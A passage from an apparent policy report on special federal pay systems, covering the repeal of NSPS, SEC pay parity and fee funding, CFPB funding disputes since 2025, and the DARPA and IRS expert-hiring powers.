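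In January 2009, 98 percent of rated employees received a payout, and raises and bonuses together averaged 8.35 percent of pay, according to Government Executive's *Pentagon issues performance pay and bonuses averaging 8.35 percent* (2009). The across-the-board raise for GS employees was 2.9 percent, not counting step increases. The American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE), the main union, objected in *Department of Defense Releases Murky Job Performance Numbers* that an average could not show whether people with the same rating had received the same raise. The objection had some merit, since the Defense Department's *2009 Payouts Complete for NSPS Employees* (2009) reported more than 1,600 pools.

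Government Executive's *Defense to probe fairness of pay for performance system* (2008) reported that the department was also examining whether the 2007 payouts had differed by race, age or gender. The magazine had obtained data on ratings, raises and bonuses through a freedom of information request. A gap between groups would not by itself prove bias, since their jobs and seniority may differ, but the department had introduced the system before it could tell staff whether its results were fair.

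Still, 43 percent of staff in NSPS told the department in a May 2007 survey that raises depended on how well people did their jobs, compared with 25 percent of its other employees, according to GAO's *Human Capital* (2009).

Congress still repealed NSPS in October 2009, in the annual defense authorization act. During the 2008 campaign, Barack Obama had said he would consider repealing or completely overhauling the system. In February 2009 the House Armed Services Committee asked the department to stop moving people into it. In June, AFGE's president, John Gage (2009), whose union represented more than 260,000 of the department's civilians, told a Defense Business Board task group that employees under NSPS disliked it, that others feared joining it, and that the department should abolish it.

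### Moving people back without a pay cut

About 226,000 employees then needed a new pay system, the Department of Defense (2010) told a Senate subcommittee. The repeal law gave the department until January 1, 2012, to move them, and most went to the General Schedule (GS). By April 2011, the department had moved 197,547, or 87 percent, according to ASMC (2011), a society of military finance staff.

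The law barred any loss of pay when employees were assigned to grades. Employees whose salaries fit within their grade moved to a step that paid at least as much. Those who earned more than the grade's top step kept their salaries but then received only half of each increase in the top rate, under the general rule for such employees.

Suppose an engineer earns $120,000 under NSPS and moves to a grade that tops out at $110,000. If the top rate rises by 2 percent, or $2,200, the engineer gets half of that, $1,100. If the top rate keeps rising by 2 percent a year, it catches up with the engineer's salary in the ninth year. The salary never falls in dollars, but it would lose buying power if prices also rose by 2 percent a year. The Congressional Research Service's *Conversion from the National Security Personnel System to Other Pay Schedules* (2011) noted that some employees might call these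 smaller raises a loss of pay, which the law forbade.

The arrangement is costly at first because the government keeps paying salaries it would no longer offer new hires. But it let Congress end the system without cutting anyone's salary, and it gave specialists less reason to leave immediately.

### Why NSPS failed where the laboratories succeeded

High costs are unlikely to explain the repeal, since Congress made NIST's system permanent even though salaries there grew much faster than those of its comparison group. Uneven payouts don't explain much either. The Commerce Department copied NIST's system in other bureaus, and that project continued even though ten employees who scored between 60 and 69 in 2002 received larger bonuses on average ($925) than those who scored between 70 and 79 ($742).

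Scale is a more plausible explanation for the failure of NSPS. The Navy brought its staff in by career path over several years, and by the late 1990s its original project covered about 12,300 people. NSPS applied one design to a workforce many times larger, with far more varied jobs. Drawing on two decades of projects, OPM itself warned against a uniform approach. But pay bands also spread to nearly 24,000 staff at other defense laboratories, each with its own plan, so covering many people was manageable when the projects were separate.

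Laboratory staff, like those in the wider Defense Department, did not always support the new pay systems. Most China Lake and San Diego staff did not favor the project when it began, though employee teams helped to design its pay and appraisal systems. OPM's *Demonstration Project Features by Project* records that no union represented the original participants. Some later projects included unionized staff. When the Navy proposed one for its warfare centers, employees wrote that they feared giving supervisors more power over their pay, according to the notice in the Federal Register (1997). The Navy went ahead, but at its Newport center it agreed with a union on a minimum budget for raises. At an Army medical research command, bargaining units that did not endorse the pay project stayed out of it. Unions had much less reason to cooperate with NSPS, and the restoration of bargaining rights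 in 2008 did not win them over.

Political sponsorship is a simpler explanation, but the change of government mattered so much because there was already an organized campaign to repeal NSPS, and a system covering more than 200,000 people was worth campaigning against. Congress renewed the Navy project under presidents of both parties, whereas NSPS belonged to one administration and was repealed within a year of the next one taking office. Its supporters could argue that it never had a fair trial, since most NSPS employees had been through only one or two pay rounds by then, and the Navy project took four years to win over half its staff.

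Imposing NSPS on unionized staff therefore looks like the most damaging difference. Their opposition probably led to repeal because of the system's scale and the change of government. This judgment rests on one failure and several survivors, and the causes overlap too much to separate. The San Diego laboratory's history suggests that managers had not given up on pay bands. The Defense Department had moved the laboratory's successor from the original Navy system into NSPS. When NSPS ended, the successor proposed a new demonstration project, according to the Navy's notice in the Federal Register.

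## US financial regulators, whose higher pay is largely funded by fees

US bank regulators have paid their staff outside the General Schedule under a law passed in 1989. This arrangement has lasted much longer than NSPS, which ended after about six years, and Congress has since extended the arrangement to other financial agencies.

### The comparability rule of 1989

Hundreds of savings and loan associations, which took deposits and mostly made home loans, failed in the 1980s, and the federal government had to repay their depositors. Regulators needed experienced examiners to inspect lenders' books and judge the quality of their loans, but private banks wanted the same people. When Congress rewrote the law on these lenders in August 1989, it also exempted their regulators from normal federal pay rules. According to GAO's *Financial Regulators* (2007), Congress wanted to remove obstacles to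 recruiting and keeping staff, and to stop the agencies from competing with one another for employees.

An examiner at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, could do much the same job at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) or at the new Office of Thrift Supervision, which took over supervision of savings institutions. If each agency could set any salary it liked, the agencies might have used higher pay to hire examiners away from one another. The U.S. Code therefore requires each agency to tell the others and Congress what it pays, and to "seek to maintain comparability" in pay and benefits. The OCC and the thrift office started new pay programs in January 1991, according to GAO's *Pay and Benefits* (1991).

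The rule sets no common scale or ceiling, so it probably does more to keep the regulators' salaries close together than to keep them low. A regulator whose pay has fallen behind can comply by raising it, and its staff will press for that, while nobody inside a better-paying agency has much reason to propose a cut.

### How the SEC joined

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets and investment firms, stayed on the GS until 2002. It could not match Wall Street salaries, but its managers were more troubled that other financial regulators paid more. *Pay Parity Implementation*, a plan the SEC sent to Congress in March 2002, put that gap at up to 40 percent. A second-year SEC attorney could earn at most $72,000, while an FDIC attorney with similar experience could earn $97,800. After a 1999 law removed many of the barriers between banking and the securities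 business, SEC staff increasingly worked alongside better-paid staff from the other regulators.

The SEC had already tried most of the ordinary remedies. In 1992 OPM let it pay experienced attorneys and accountants special rates about 10 percent above base pay. Turnover fell for a while, but locality pay began to erode the premium in 1994. The SEC also paid retention allowances of 5 to 20 percent to 53 employees. It decided against pay bands because many of its staff already earned close to the maximum a band would allow.

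In January 2002 Congress passed a law that reduced the fees the securities industry paid and let the SEC set its own salaries. The fees had been bringing in far more than the SEC's budget. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Securities Fees and SEC Pay Parity*, those who wanted lower fees argued that the surplus was an unwarranted tax on raising capital. The U.S. Code requires the SEC to consult the bank regulators and seek to keep its pay comparable with theirs. In April 2002 the SEC told Congress that it was not aiming to match private-sector pay.

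The SEC planned to raise everyone's pay by at least 8 percent in Washington and 11 percent in New York, with larger increases for many experienced attorneys, accountants and examiners. It also put supervisors on separate levels paying about 6 percent more. Under the General Schedule, a branch chief often had the same grade as the people in the branch and sometimes earned less.

### What the premium is worth now

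The table compares salaries in Washington. The SEC figures are for 2025 and combine the basic pay ranges and locality rate in its *Compensation Overview*. The GS figures are OPM's for 2026, so the table slightly understates the SEC's premium. The SEC's pay range for each grade is the same for technologists, examiners and economists.

| GS grade and SEC equivalent | GS salary range | SEC salary range | Premium at the bottom | Premium at the top |
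|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-12, SEC grade 12 | $102,415–$133,142 | $111,022–$188,104 | 8% | 41% |
| GS-13, SEC grade 13 | $121,785–$158,322 | $132,026–$223,677 | 8% | 41% |
| GS-14, SEC grade 14 | $143,913–$187,093 | $151,597–$256,833 | 5% | 37% |
| GS-15, SEC grade 16 | $169,279–$197,200 | $173,127–$289,400 | 2% | 47% |

The premium is largest at the top of each pay range. A technologist with little experience gains a few thousand dollars by choosing the SEC over another agency, while one at the top of grade 14 earns about $70,000 more than the GS would pay. The SEC sets starting salaries with a formula based on experience, and most are below the maximum. The system therefore mostly rewards experienced people, whom the GS cap affects most.

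The top salaries nearly close the average gap that CBO measured for people with doctorates and professional degrees, who would have needed a raise of about 40 percent to match their private-sector counterparts. They are still well below what large law firms and technology companies pay their best people.

### Whether people stopped leaving

Turnover at the SEC was much lower after 2002 than before, but the sharpest recorded fall came too early for the new pay system to have caused it. The figures for 1994 to 2001 come from the SEC's plan and cover permanent staff. Those for 2020 and 2022 come from the SEC's inspector general, as reported in The Block's *Government report* (2022), and may use a slightly different definition.

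| Fiscal year | All SEC staff | SEC attorneys | SEC accountants | SEC examiners | Whole government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 9.6% | 13.9% | 6.9% | 5.5% | 7.8% |
| 1996 | 9.5% | 11.3% | 9.0% | 10.3% | 7.0% |
| 1998 | 12.5% | 15.2% | 12.9% | 10.5% | 7.1% |
| 2000 | 13.8% | 17.5% | 13.8% | 13.9% | 6.8% |
| 2001 | 8.5% | 9.9% | 7.0% | 9.3% | 6.4% |
| 2020 | 3.8% | n/a | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| 2022 (to September 20) | 6.4% | 8.4% | n/a | n/a | n/a |

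The SEC's turnover fell by more than a third between 2000 and 2001, before it had pay parity. The SEC believed that new special rates, which took effect in March 2001, had helped. But the technology boom had also ended by then, and firms that had been hiring securities lawyers and accountants had less work for them.

GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2001) drew on answers from 1,380 current and 336 former attorneys, accountants and examiners, and the overwhelming majority gave pay as their main reason for leaving or thinking of leaving. When GAO surveyed the same occupations again in spring 2004 for its *Securities and Exchange Commission Human Capital Survey* (2004), staff were significantly more satisfied with their pay. They were also more satisfied with flexible hours and working from home, which the SEC had expanded over the same period, so the survey can't separate the effects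 of pay and working arrangements on their willingness to stay. GAO left out anyone hired in the previous three years to make the two groups comparable. But many of the people most unhappy with their pay in 2001 had presumably left by 2004, which would have raised the average satisfaction of those who remained.

The SEC was also growing. After a series of corporate failures and accounting frauds, Congress increased the SEC's appropriation for fiscal 2003 by 45 percent, according to GAO. In *Securities and Exchange Commission*, GAO's testimony to a House subcommittee, Hillman (2003) described plans for 842 new posts and difficulty in filling them, so higher pay evidently did not make hiring easy. A growing agency offers more promotions, and the scandals may have made the SEC's work more attractive.

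Comparing 2000 with 2022 is more informative because private employers were hiring eagerly in both years. Attorney turnover at the SEC was 17.5 percent in 2000 and 8.4 percent in 2022. Telework, the age of the workforce and much else also changed over those two decades, but the drop is large, and pay parity probably explains part of it. The SEC's 2002 plan provides some further support, reporting that turnover at the regulators already exempt from the GS was around or slightly below the government average. Higher pay did less to retain the SEC's most senior people. In 2022, 20.8 percent of its senior officers left, which the inspector general called "most concerning".

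Raising everyone's pay was an expensive way to keep people. The SEC expected parity to cost $76 million in fiscal 2003, or about $25,000 for each of its roughly 3,000 employees. Its goal was to bring turnover closer to the government average. The cost of each extra person kept depends heavily on the starting point:

- From the turnover rate of 2000, reaching that average would keep about 210 more people a year, at about $360,000 each.
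- From the rate of 2001, it would keep about 62 more, at about $1.2 million each.

This calculation understates the value of pay parity because it attributes the whole cost to retention and leaves out any benefit from better recruits. In the fall of 2001, more law students had turned down the SEC's job offers than accepted them. The SEC also estimated that new hires were at most half as productive as experienced staff after one year and 80 percent as productive after two, so replacing someone cost much more than advertising the job.

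### Comparisons between regulators

The SEC gave higher pay to all its staff, which avoided the resentment that comes from putting a few highly paid specialists among colleagues on normal pay. Staff still compared their pay with that at other agencies, a comparison that the comparability rule makes official. Card and colleagues found that California university employees compared themselves mainly with people in their own department, but SEC staff knew what the bank regulators paid because the agencies' staff did similar work and sometimes worked together.

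The arrangement also spread to agencies that had been left out. In May 2002, four months after the SEC gained its new powers, Congress added the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, to the U.S. Code's comparability rule. Each addition strengthens the case for the next agency with similar work and lower pay. The regulators also compete for staff with agencies outside finance. A GS-14 IT specialist in another Washington department can move to the SEC for a higher salary and keep a federal pension, so the SEC probably draws some of its recruits from other agencies.

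Unions have more influence over pay at these agencies than in most of the government, where Congress sets salaries and leaves little to bargain over. The SEC had to negotiate parts of its new system with the National Treasury Employees Union, but it expected the result to stay close to its proposal. It also planned to replace automatic step increases with raises that a supervisor would recommend in writing, a board would review and the head of the office would approve.

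Staff accepted this less readily than the raises. In GAO's 2004 survey, they were less satisfied than in 2001 with their immediate supervisors, and more dissatisfied with how consistently managers applied the appraisal system and whether it motivated staff. The SEC had introduced a new appraisal system only the year before. SEC employees, like those under NSPS, had doubts about the people judging them, but at the SEC the judgments came with a large pay increase, and no comparable campaign for repeal followed.

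### Who supplies the money and who releases it

Financial regulators are often described as fee-funded, but the term covers arrangements that give Congress very different amounts of control.

| Agency | Source of its money | Annual appropriation needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Bank regulators, such as the OCC and FDIC | Assessments and insurance premiums paid by banks | No |
| SEC | Fees on securities transactions and registrations | Yes |
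| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Transfers from the Federal Reserve, the central bank | No, up to a legal ceiling |
| CFTC | General government revenue | Yes |

When the SEC won pay parity, it expected to collect $1.33 billion in fees in fiscal 2003, more than 17 times the $76 million cost of the new salaries, but it could spend only what Congress appropriated. The White House budget office refused to include the $76 million in the president's request, though it was willing to let the SEC ask Congress for permission to use about $25 million left over from earlier fees. GAO's *SEC Operations* (2002) warned that without funding, parity would bring little relief in the short term. The fees alone had not been enough to secure the record budget increase of February 2003, which followed the corporate scandals.

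Bank regulators do not face that obstacle, which is why proposals to fund AI oversight through fees are attractive. Events since January 2025, especially at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, have tested how far this protection goes.

### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau since 2025

Congress created the Bureau in 2010, after the financial crisis, to oversee mortgages, credit cards and other consumer lending. The law requires the Bureau to pay at least as well as the Federal Reserve Board does. It also funds the Bureau outside the annual appropriations process, so that future Congresses could not use that process to cut off its money. Each quarter the Bureau's director decides how much it reasonably needs, and the Federal Reserve transfers that amount, up to a yearly limit.

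Until 2025, the Bureau could draw up to 12 percent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. The budget law of July 2025, known as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, reduced that ceiling to 6.5 percent, which lowered the maximum for fiscal 2025 from about $823 million to about $446 million. The Bureau kept its power to pay higher salaries, but the money available for them fell by nearly half. Congress used a special budget procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority, so a change in the majority was enough to make the cut possible.

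The Bureau's own leaders had tried earlier to cut off its money. In February 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, who was also the president's budget director, told the Federal Reserve that the Bureau needed no money for the next quarter. In November the administration argued that the Federal Reserve could lawfully transfer money only from profits, and that it had no profits. In September 2026 a federal judge ruled the attempt to cut off the money unlawful and unconstitutional, after two other judges had reached similar decisions, according to Berry (2026), in *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*.

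The administration also tried to dismiss up to 90 percent of the Bureau's staff, who numbered about 1,700 at the start of 2025. A district judge temporarily barred the mass layoffs in March 2025, and a year later the Justice Department submitted a smaller plan. Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans* (2026) says the plan would cut about two-thirds of staff, while Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court* says around half of the remaining workforce. Both can be right if Reuters counted from the larger staff of early 2025. In June 2026 the appeals court refused to let the layoffs start immediately and sent the plan to the district judge.

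In July the Bureau and its union agreed to pause mass layoffs until the Senate confirms a permanent director, and the judge ratified the agreement (Berry, 2026, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*). The president's nominee, Brian Johnson, a former deputy director, told senators that he had an "open mind" about how many staff the Bureau needs (Law360, *Trump CFPB Pick Says He Has 'Open Mind' On Staffing Levels*). The Senate Banking Committee advanced his nomination on a party-line vote in September (Williams, 2026, *CFPB director-designate Brian Johnson clears Senate Banking*).

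Litigation has therefore saved many jobs, at least for now, but judges can't make an agency's leaders use its staff well. According to Sweet (2026), in *Trump names former CFPB official Brian Johnson*, the Bureau has been largely inoperable since the change of president, and much of its recent activity has been to undo its earlier work.

### What fee funding protects

The SEC kept its appropriation, fees and pay scale in 2025 but still lost about 18 percent of its staff by the end of September. Staffing across the government fell by 12 percent, according to PYMNTS's *SEC Staffing Levels Dip 18% Under Trump*. The SEC's loss was larger than its turnover in any year from 1994 to 2001, a period the agency had called a staffing crisis.

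GAO's *Securities And Exchange Commission* (2026) reports that over 12 percent of staff accepted incentives to leave in fiscal 2025, which would account for about two-thirds of the SEC's staff losses. The SEC also required everyone to return to the office full time, and employees told GAO they were worried about the cuts and the end of telework. Offers of money to leave appeal most to people who can easily find another job, often the people special pay is meant to keep. The division that oversees investment funds lost 24 percent of its staff and told GAO that it had "lost expertise on rulemaking", according to Bloomberg's *SEC Division Overseeing Private Credit Firms Lost 24% of Staff* (2026).

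The SEC is an imperfect test of whether fee income protects staffing because it needs an appropriation, but agencies that don't need one also shrank. In the spring of 2025 the FDIC and the National Credit Union Administration, which supervises credit unions, each set out to cut about a fifth of their staff, largely through buyouts and early retirement. Because they had independent income, neither had to make cuts to save taxpayers' money, but their leaders chose to follow the administration's policy of a smaller government.

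Fees protect salaries from an appropriations committee that refuses to fund them. The SEC, by contrast, had trouble getting its higher pay funded in 2002. Fees give little protection against an agency head who wants fewer staff, or a Congress willing to rewrite the funding law. They may not be essential to keeping a higher pay scale, since the CFTC has no fee income of its own and has kept a separate pay system since 2002 on ordinary appropriations. Like the fee-funded regulators, it has a permanent law that covers the whole agency, and a group of peers whose salaries it can cite whenever someone proposes returning to the GS.

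## A few highly paid experts on fixed terms: DARPA and the US tax agency

The financial regulators raised pay for nearly all their employees. In 1998 Congress tried something narrower at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects federal taxes. It let each agency bypass normal hiring rules to appoint a few dozen outside experts for up to four years, and it set both powers to expire. Congress kept extending DARPA's power and eventually made it permanent. It let the IRS's power lapse in 2013, and the last of the IRS experts had to leave four years later.

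### DARPA's experimental hiring power

The Defense Department set up DARPA in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, to pursue technology that the military services considered too risky or too distant. DARPA has no laboratories. About 100 program managers each pick a technical problem, pay universities and companies to work on it, and stop projects that are failing. A manager usually stays three to five years.

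DARPA relied on short-term staff long before 1998, often borrowing researchers whose universities kept them on the payroll. Hiring from a company was harder because the candidate had to go through federal recruitment, with a public announcement and a formal ranking of applicants, and then accept a government salary. The defense authorization act of October 1998 let the Defense Department appoint up to 20 outside scientists and engineers to DARPA without those steps, so a director who had found the right person could make an offer directly. Congress had given the IRS a similar power three months earlier.

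| Original terms, 1998 | DARPA | IRS |
|---|---|---|
| Posts at any one time | 20 | 40 |
| Longest appointment | 4 years, plus up to 2 more | 4 years |
| Pay limit | Top salary for senior scientific posts, plus limited extra payments | The vice president's salary, including bonuses |
| Life of the power | 5 years | 10 years |

Neither law supplied money, so both agencies paid the experts from their ordinary budgets.

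The IRS could pay much more. *The Internal Revenue Service Has Not Used Critical Position Pay Authority* (2017), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which audits the IRS, compares several such powers. It lists a salary limit of $172,100 in January 2017 for the Energy Department's copy of DARPA's power. That was only $10,200 above the GS cap, while the vice president's salary was $240,100. For the research agencies, quick hiring was probably worth at least as much as the higher salary.

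Congress extended DARPA's power several times and raised the number of posts, eventually to more than 100. In December 2016 it made the power permanent. The permanent version also lets DARPA's director pay up to five people as much as 150 percent of a cabinet secretary's official salary, or about $380,000 at 2026 rates.

Congress soon let military laboratories and two intelligence agencies also make a smaller number of these appointments. When it created agencies modeled on DARPA for energy research in 2007 and for health in 2022, it gave both their own hiring powers and set three-year terms for their program managers. A more recent proposal would create 15 expert posts for AI testing.

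### Turnover as a working method

DARPA hires program managers for fixed terms because it wants turnover. A new manager brings recent knowledge of a field and has no reason to defend a predecessor's projects. A manager on a fixed term also has no long agency career to protect, which makes it easier to back an idea that may fail. Fixed terms help with recruiting too, since a professor or company engineer who would not spend twenty years in government may accept four.

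The main drawback of fixed terms is that the agency loses what its managers know when they leave. A successor may not know why an earlier project failed and may pay to repeat it. A good project can also lose its only supporter halfway through if the next manager has different ideas. The armed services often need longer than one manager's term to test and adopt a new technology.

DARPA limits these losses in a few ways. Its contracting and finance staff have ordinary careers, and its technical support contractors often stay when managers leave, although this means private firms hold some of the agency's institutional knowledge. Staggered terms also help. If 100 managers each serve four years and their start dates are spread evenly, about 25 leave each year and the other 75 can brief the newcomers.

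Supporters of the model cite DARPA's record, which includes the first stealth aircraft and the network that grew into the internet. These successes suggest that planned turnover is compatible with very good work, at least in an agency that also has plenty of money and unusual freedom to choose its projects. They can't be evidence for the 1998 hiring power, because both came decades before it.

### How the IRS used its power

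The IRS got its power in a law that reorganized the agency after years of complaints about its service and computer systems. Congress called the power "streamlined critical pay" because the IRS needed no approval from OPM or the White House budget office. Each post had to require an extremely high level of expertise, and the Treasury secretary had to approve it. The law also excluded the experts from union bargaining and the usual protections against dismissal.

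Over 15 years the IRS filled 168 posts with 102 people, according to TIGTA's *The Internal Revenue Service's Use of Its Streamlined Critical Pay Authority* (2014). Of those posts, 93 were in information technology and 36 were at headquarters. From 2010 to 2013 the experts earned about $198,000 on average, compared with about $179,000 for the highest-paid career executives. TIGTA put the extra salary cost at about $1.7 million over the four years. Some experts earned less than the top career executives, so the IRS was using the authority to hire them quickly rather than to pay them more.

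The IRS once spent more on finding experts than on their extra pay. It paid search firms $3.2 million, according to TIGTA's 2003 report *Oversight of Streamlined Critical Pay Authority Could Be Improved*, and hired 23 people through them, at a search cost of about $139,000 per hire. From 2010 to 2013 the IRS used job advertisements instead, spent about $60,000 in total and hired seven people.

DARPA used fixed terms to bring in new people, but the IRS often worked around its four-year limit to keep the experts it had. In practice, the limit applied to each post rather than each person, so the IRS could give an expert a new term if the duties of the next post were different enough. Of the 102 people, 39 held two or more appointments, and one stayed for ten and a half years. TIGTA's figures imply that the 74 people who had left the program by April 2014 had spent an average of about 3.4 years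 in it.

TIGTA was more concerned about who approved the appointments. In November 2009 the Treasury Department passed its approval power to the IRS commissioner, which removed the only outside check in the law. The commissioner had approved 42 of the 47 appointments that TIGTA examined. In six of 23 cases, the commissioner approved both the job description and the candidate on the same day. The 2003 audit had found that the IRS often had a candidate before it had an approved post.

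This can be a sensible way to hire a rare specialist, since an agency may have to shape a job around the one person willing to take it. But it also makes it harder to show that the post was critical in the first place. TIGTA still concluded that the IRS had followed the law, justified the posts and chosen people with suitable experience. TIGTA checked legality and cost, but nobody appears to have measured whether the experts improved the IRS's technology.

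### How one missed renewal emptied the posts

Congress extended the IRS's power in December 2007 and again, by about ten weeks, in 2013. It then let the power expire on September 30, 2013. The IRS could no longer use it to appoint anyone, but experts already appointed could finish their terms.

| Date | What happened | Experts in post |
|---|---|---|
| July 1998 | Congress creates the power for ten years | 0 |
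| September 30, 2013 | The power lapses | n/a |
| April 2014 | Existing terms continue | 28 |
| July 2014 | Existing terms continue | 25 |
| March 2017 | Most terms have ended | 6 |
| September 30, 2017 | The last terms must end | 0 |
| July 2019 | Congress revives the power | 0 |
| March 2020 | The first new expert starts | 1 |
| September 2020 | Two more experts start | 7 |
| September 30, 2025 | The revived power expires | n/a |

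Expiring terms explain the decline. If an agency fills 40 posts by making ten four-year appointments a year, and then loses the authority to make them, it has 30 experts after one year, 20 after two, ten after three and none after four. On the same assumptions, the IRS's 28 experts of April 2014 would have fallen to about 25 by July and four by March 2017, and the actual numbers were 25 and six.

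A lapse of this kind does little visible damage at first. No one loses a job on the day the power expires, and most of the experts are still at work a year later, when Congress has turned to other matters. Permanent staff on a special salary scale, by contrast, would not have to leave because of a ban on new appointments.

Three of the last six experts at the IRS were its director of enterprise architecture (who oversaw how its computer systems fit together), its director of data management and a senior engineer. The other three worked at headquarters on online services, risk and a special project. In 2016 the IRS commissioner, John Koskinen, told a House subcommittee that losing the power had made it "very difficult, if not impossible" to recruit and keep technical experts. Koskinen was arguing for the power to be restored, but the departures are documented.

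### The alternative that the IRS left unused

Throughout this period, the IRS was also able to ask OPM for critical position pay, which has been available to agencies since 1990. It allows a higher salary for an exceptionally well-qualified person in an important post. Up to 800 federal employees can receive it at once, but only four did in 2015. Six of the ten agencies with permission to use it weren't paying it to anyone, including the FBI, which had approval for 24 posts.

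An agency must show that it could not fill the post by other means, then wait weeks or months for OPM and the White House budget office to agree. Many agencies have their own, faster power. A personnel official at one agency gave TIGTA another reason for not paying the premium, which was that an expert might earn more than their manager and the agency wanted to avoid dissension among its staff. Card and colleagues measured this resentment in California, but here the fear of it was enough to deter the agency.

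The IRS expected Congress to restore the agency's own power to offer special pay, so it did not apply for critical position pay. In 2017 it was still preparing its first request, covering three posts, which it planned to submit that November. The holders of two of those posts, the directors of enterprise architecture and data management, had to leave by the end of September.

TIGTA gave the salary limit for this route as $207,800, the general ceiling, but the IRS may have been able to pay more. A separate section of the 1998 law, which had no end date, allows critical pay for IRS posts up to the vice president's salary. In 2007, Congress gave OPM the authority to approve that pay, according to the U.S. Code. Approval would still have been slow, but the IRS could have sought it in 2013 instead of waiting four years.

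### Revival in 2019 and a second expiry

The IRS asked Congress to restore streamlined critical pay in every annual budget request after 2013. Congress did so in the Taxpayer First Act of July 2019, but only for IT posts. The House committee responsible for tax law argued that the IRS needed private-sector experts to protect taxpayers from identity theft and refund fraud.

The IRS took nine months to bring in its first expert under the new law and almost 15 months to bring in seven, as TIGTA's *Streamlined Critical Pay Authority for Information Technology Positions Is Being Successfully Implemented* (2021) shows. The recruits included the heads of enterprise operations, infrastructure, web applications and online services. In February 2021 the IRS was still trying to fill three more posts, including two directors for technical integration and cybersecurity.

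The power removed some layers of approval, but the IRS still chose carefully. For the web applications post, it received 210 applications, found 44 people who met the basic requirements, and made one offer. Candidates went through two resume reviews and two interview panels, followed by background and tax checks that took four to six weeks. Three of the seven recruits got a raise when they joined the IRS, but the other four generally earned less than they had in the private sector, even though the limit on total pay was $253,300 in 2020.

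At that pace, the IRS would have made five or six appointments a year. With four-year terms, the number of experts would never have risen much above 22, however many posts the law allowed. The IRS had identified only ten posts to fill and was recruiting during a pandemic, so it might have hired faster otherwise. Still, an agency that loses all its experts can't expect to replace them in the same year the law is restored.

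Congress set the new power to expire on September 30, 2025, and it very probably did. The U.S. Code's *Streamlined critical pay authority for information technology positions*, in a version current through Public Law 119-73, still gives that end date. Congress made both earlier extensions through spending laws, but the House Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for financial services and general government* (2025), a draft of the next spending law, has no renewal in its IRS provisions. The final spending law for 2026, Public Law 119-75, came later and would have been the most likely place for a late renewal.

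The original terms of the seven experts from 2020 had to end by September 2024, although the IRS could have moved some of them into different posts for another term. If the IRS has appointed nobody under this power since its hiring freeze began in January 2025, the last terms will end by January 2029.

By the time the power expired, the IRS was shrinking its technology staff. It lost about a quarter of its IT employees in the first five months of 2025, according to TIGTA's *Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Internal Revenue Service* (2025). In March of that year it put 48 senior IT employees on leave, including 27 who were key managers or had been recruited for their expertise in restructuring. These 27 resemble the experts whom streamlined critical pay was meant to attract, but TIGTA does not say whether they were hired under it.

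The IRS said it would fill gaps in critical expertise by hiring from outside, transferring staff internally and letting some people withdraw their resignations. In its *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report* for fiscal 2027, the IRS plans for 4,778 IT staff on its regular budget, down from 6,195 in 2025. Some IT executives returned from long paid leave in September 2026 (Heckman, 2026, *‘Nobody knows anything.’*). In November, an IRS executive told staff that DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team, had wanted a smaller technology workforce and had cut about 1,400 IT jobs (Heckman, 2026, *‘A team without a game plan.’*). The people affected still worked for the IRS but did not know what they would do next. An agency that is shrinking its IT workforce has little use for the power to recruit at $250,000, and renewing that power would not by itself bring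 outside experts back.

### Why Congress kept one power and dropped the other

Congress could renew DARPA's power more reliably because it was part of the defense authorization act, which has passed every year for more than six decades. This gave the armed services committees a regular chance to extend it. The IRS has no such annual bill, so its supporters had to find room in a spending law or wait for a rare reform of tax administration, such as the one in 2019.

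The IRS also had more enemies. In May 2013, four months before the lapse, TIGTA reported that the IRS had singled out conservative groups for extra scrutiny when they applied for tax-exempt status. Many members of Congress then looked for ways to punish the agency, and few would have wanted to defend higher salaries for its leaders. The cost can't have been a serious objection, since the extra pay came to about $425,000 a year in an agency that spends billions.

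The quality of the experts' work probably mattered less than either of these. Congress had no rigorous evaluation of the experts at DARPA or the IRS when it made its decisions. The IRS Oversight Board, which Congress created in 1998 to supervise the agency, had recommended in May 2013 that the power continue for at least five years and perhaps permanently. The board also wanted a yearly assessment, tighter limits on nontechnical posts, and the option, which DARPA already had, of extending a term by up to two years.

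### When a short term suits technical work

The SEC's estimates of how quickly new staff learn allow a rough estimate of how much work is lost with short terms. Suppose a recruit contributes nothing on the first day, half as much as an experienced colleague after one year, 80 percent as much after two years, and the same amount after three. Over a four-year term, the recruit would do about 70 percent of the work of an experienced person. The figure would be 45 percent for a two-year term, as in the federal digital service units, and 80 percent for six years, the longest DARPA's law allows. These figures are probably too low for a leading specialist whose skills transfer easily, since that person should start well above zero.

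Four-year appointments may be about right for someone who has to learn an old and complicated system. The IRS's main system for processing individual tax returns is more than 60 years old. In 2024 the IRS ran its replacement alongside it for a second filing season, but had not yet retired the original. An outside expert can choose a better design for such a system, but much of the work depends on knowing why earlier programmers built it as they did, and few people outside the IRS know that. Projects this long also outlast any four-year appointment, so the expert who makes the important decisions may leave before anyone knows whether they were right.

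DARPA's work fits short terms much better. A program manager can start and finish a project within one appointment, and the universities and companies that do the research keep most of the detailed knowledge. The manager mainly contributes judgment about which ideas to fund, and that judgment goes out of date as a field changes. A manager who stayed for 20 years might therefore know the research less well than a new one, despite knowing DARPA better.

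Fixed terms therefore make sense for people who bring knowledge an agency lacks, provided that permanent colleagues can learn it and continue the work after they leave. They are a poor fit for jobs in which people become valuable mainly through what they learn there. The IRS used fixed terms for both, and its habit of reappointing experts suggests that managers often wanted permanent technical leaders but had no better way to pay them. A permanent salary scale would have been better for those leadership jobs, with fewer fixed terms, kept for visiting specialists.

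Where an agency uses fixed terms, the law should let it keep making appointments. With a four-year limit on each expert, the agency replaces people a few at a time, but if the appointment power itself expires because Congress doesn't renew it in time, the agency loses them all and has nobody left to train the next group.

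## Higher pay tables for federal IT staff, in 2001 and at Veterans Affairs

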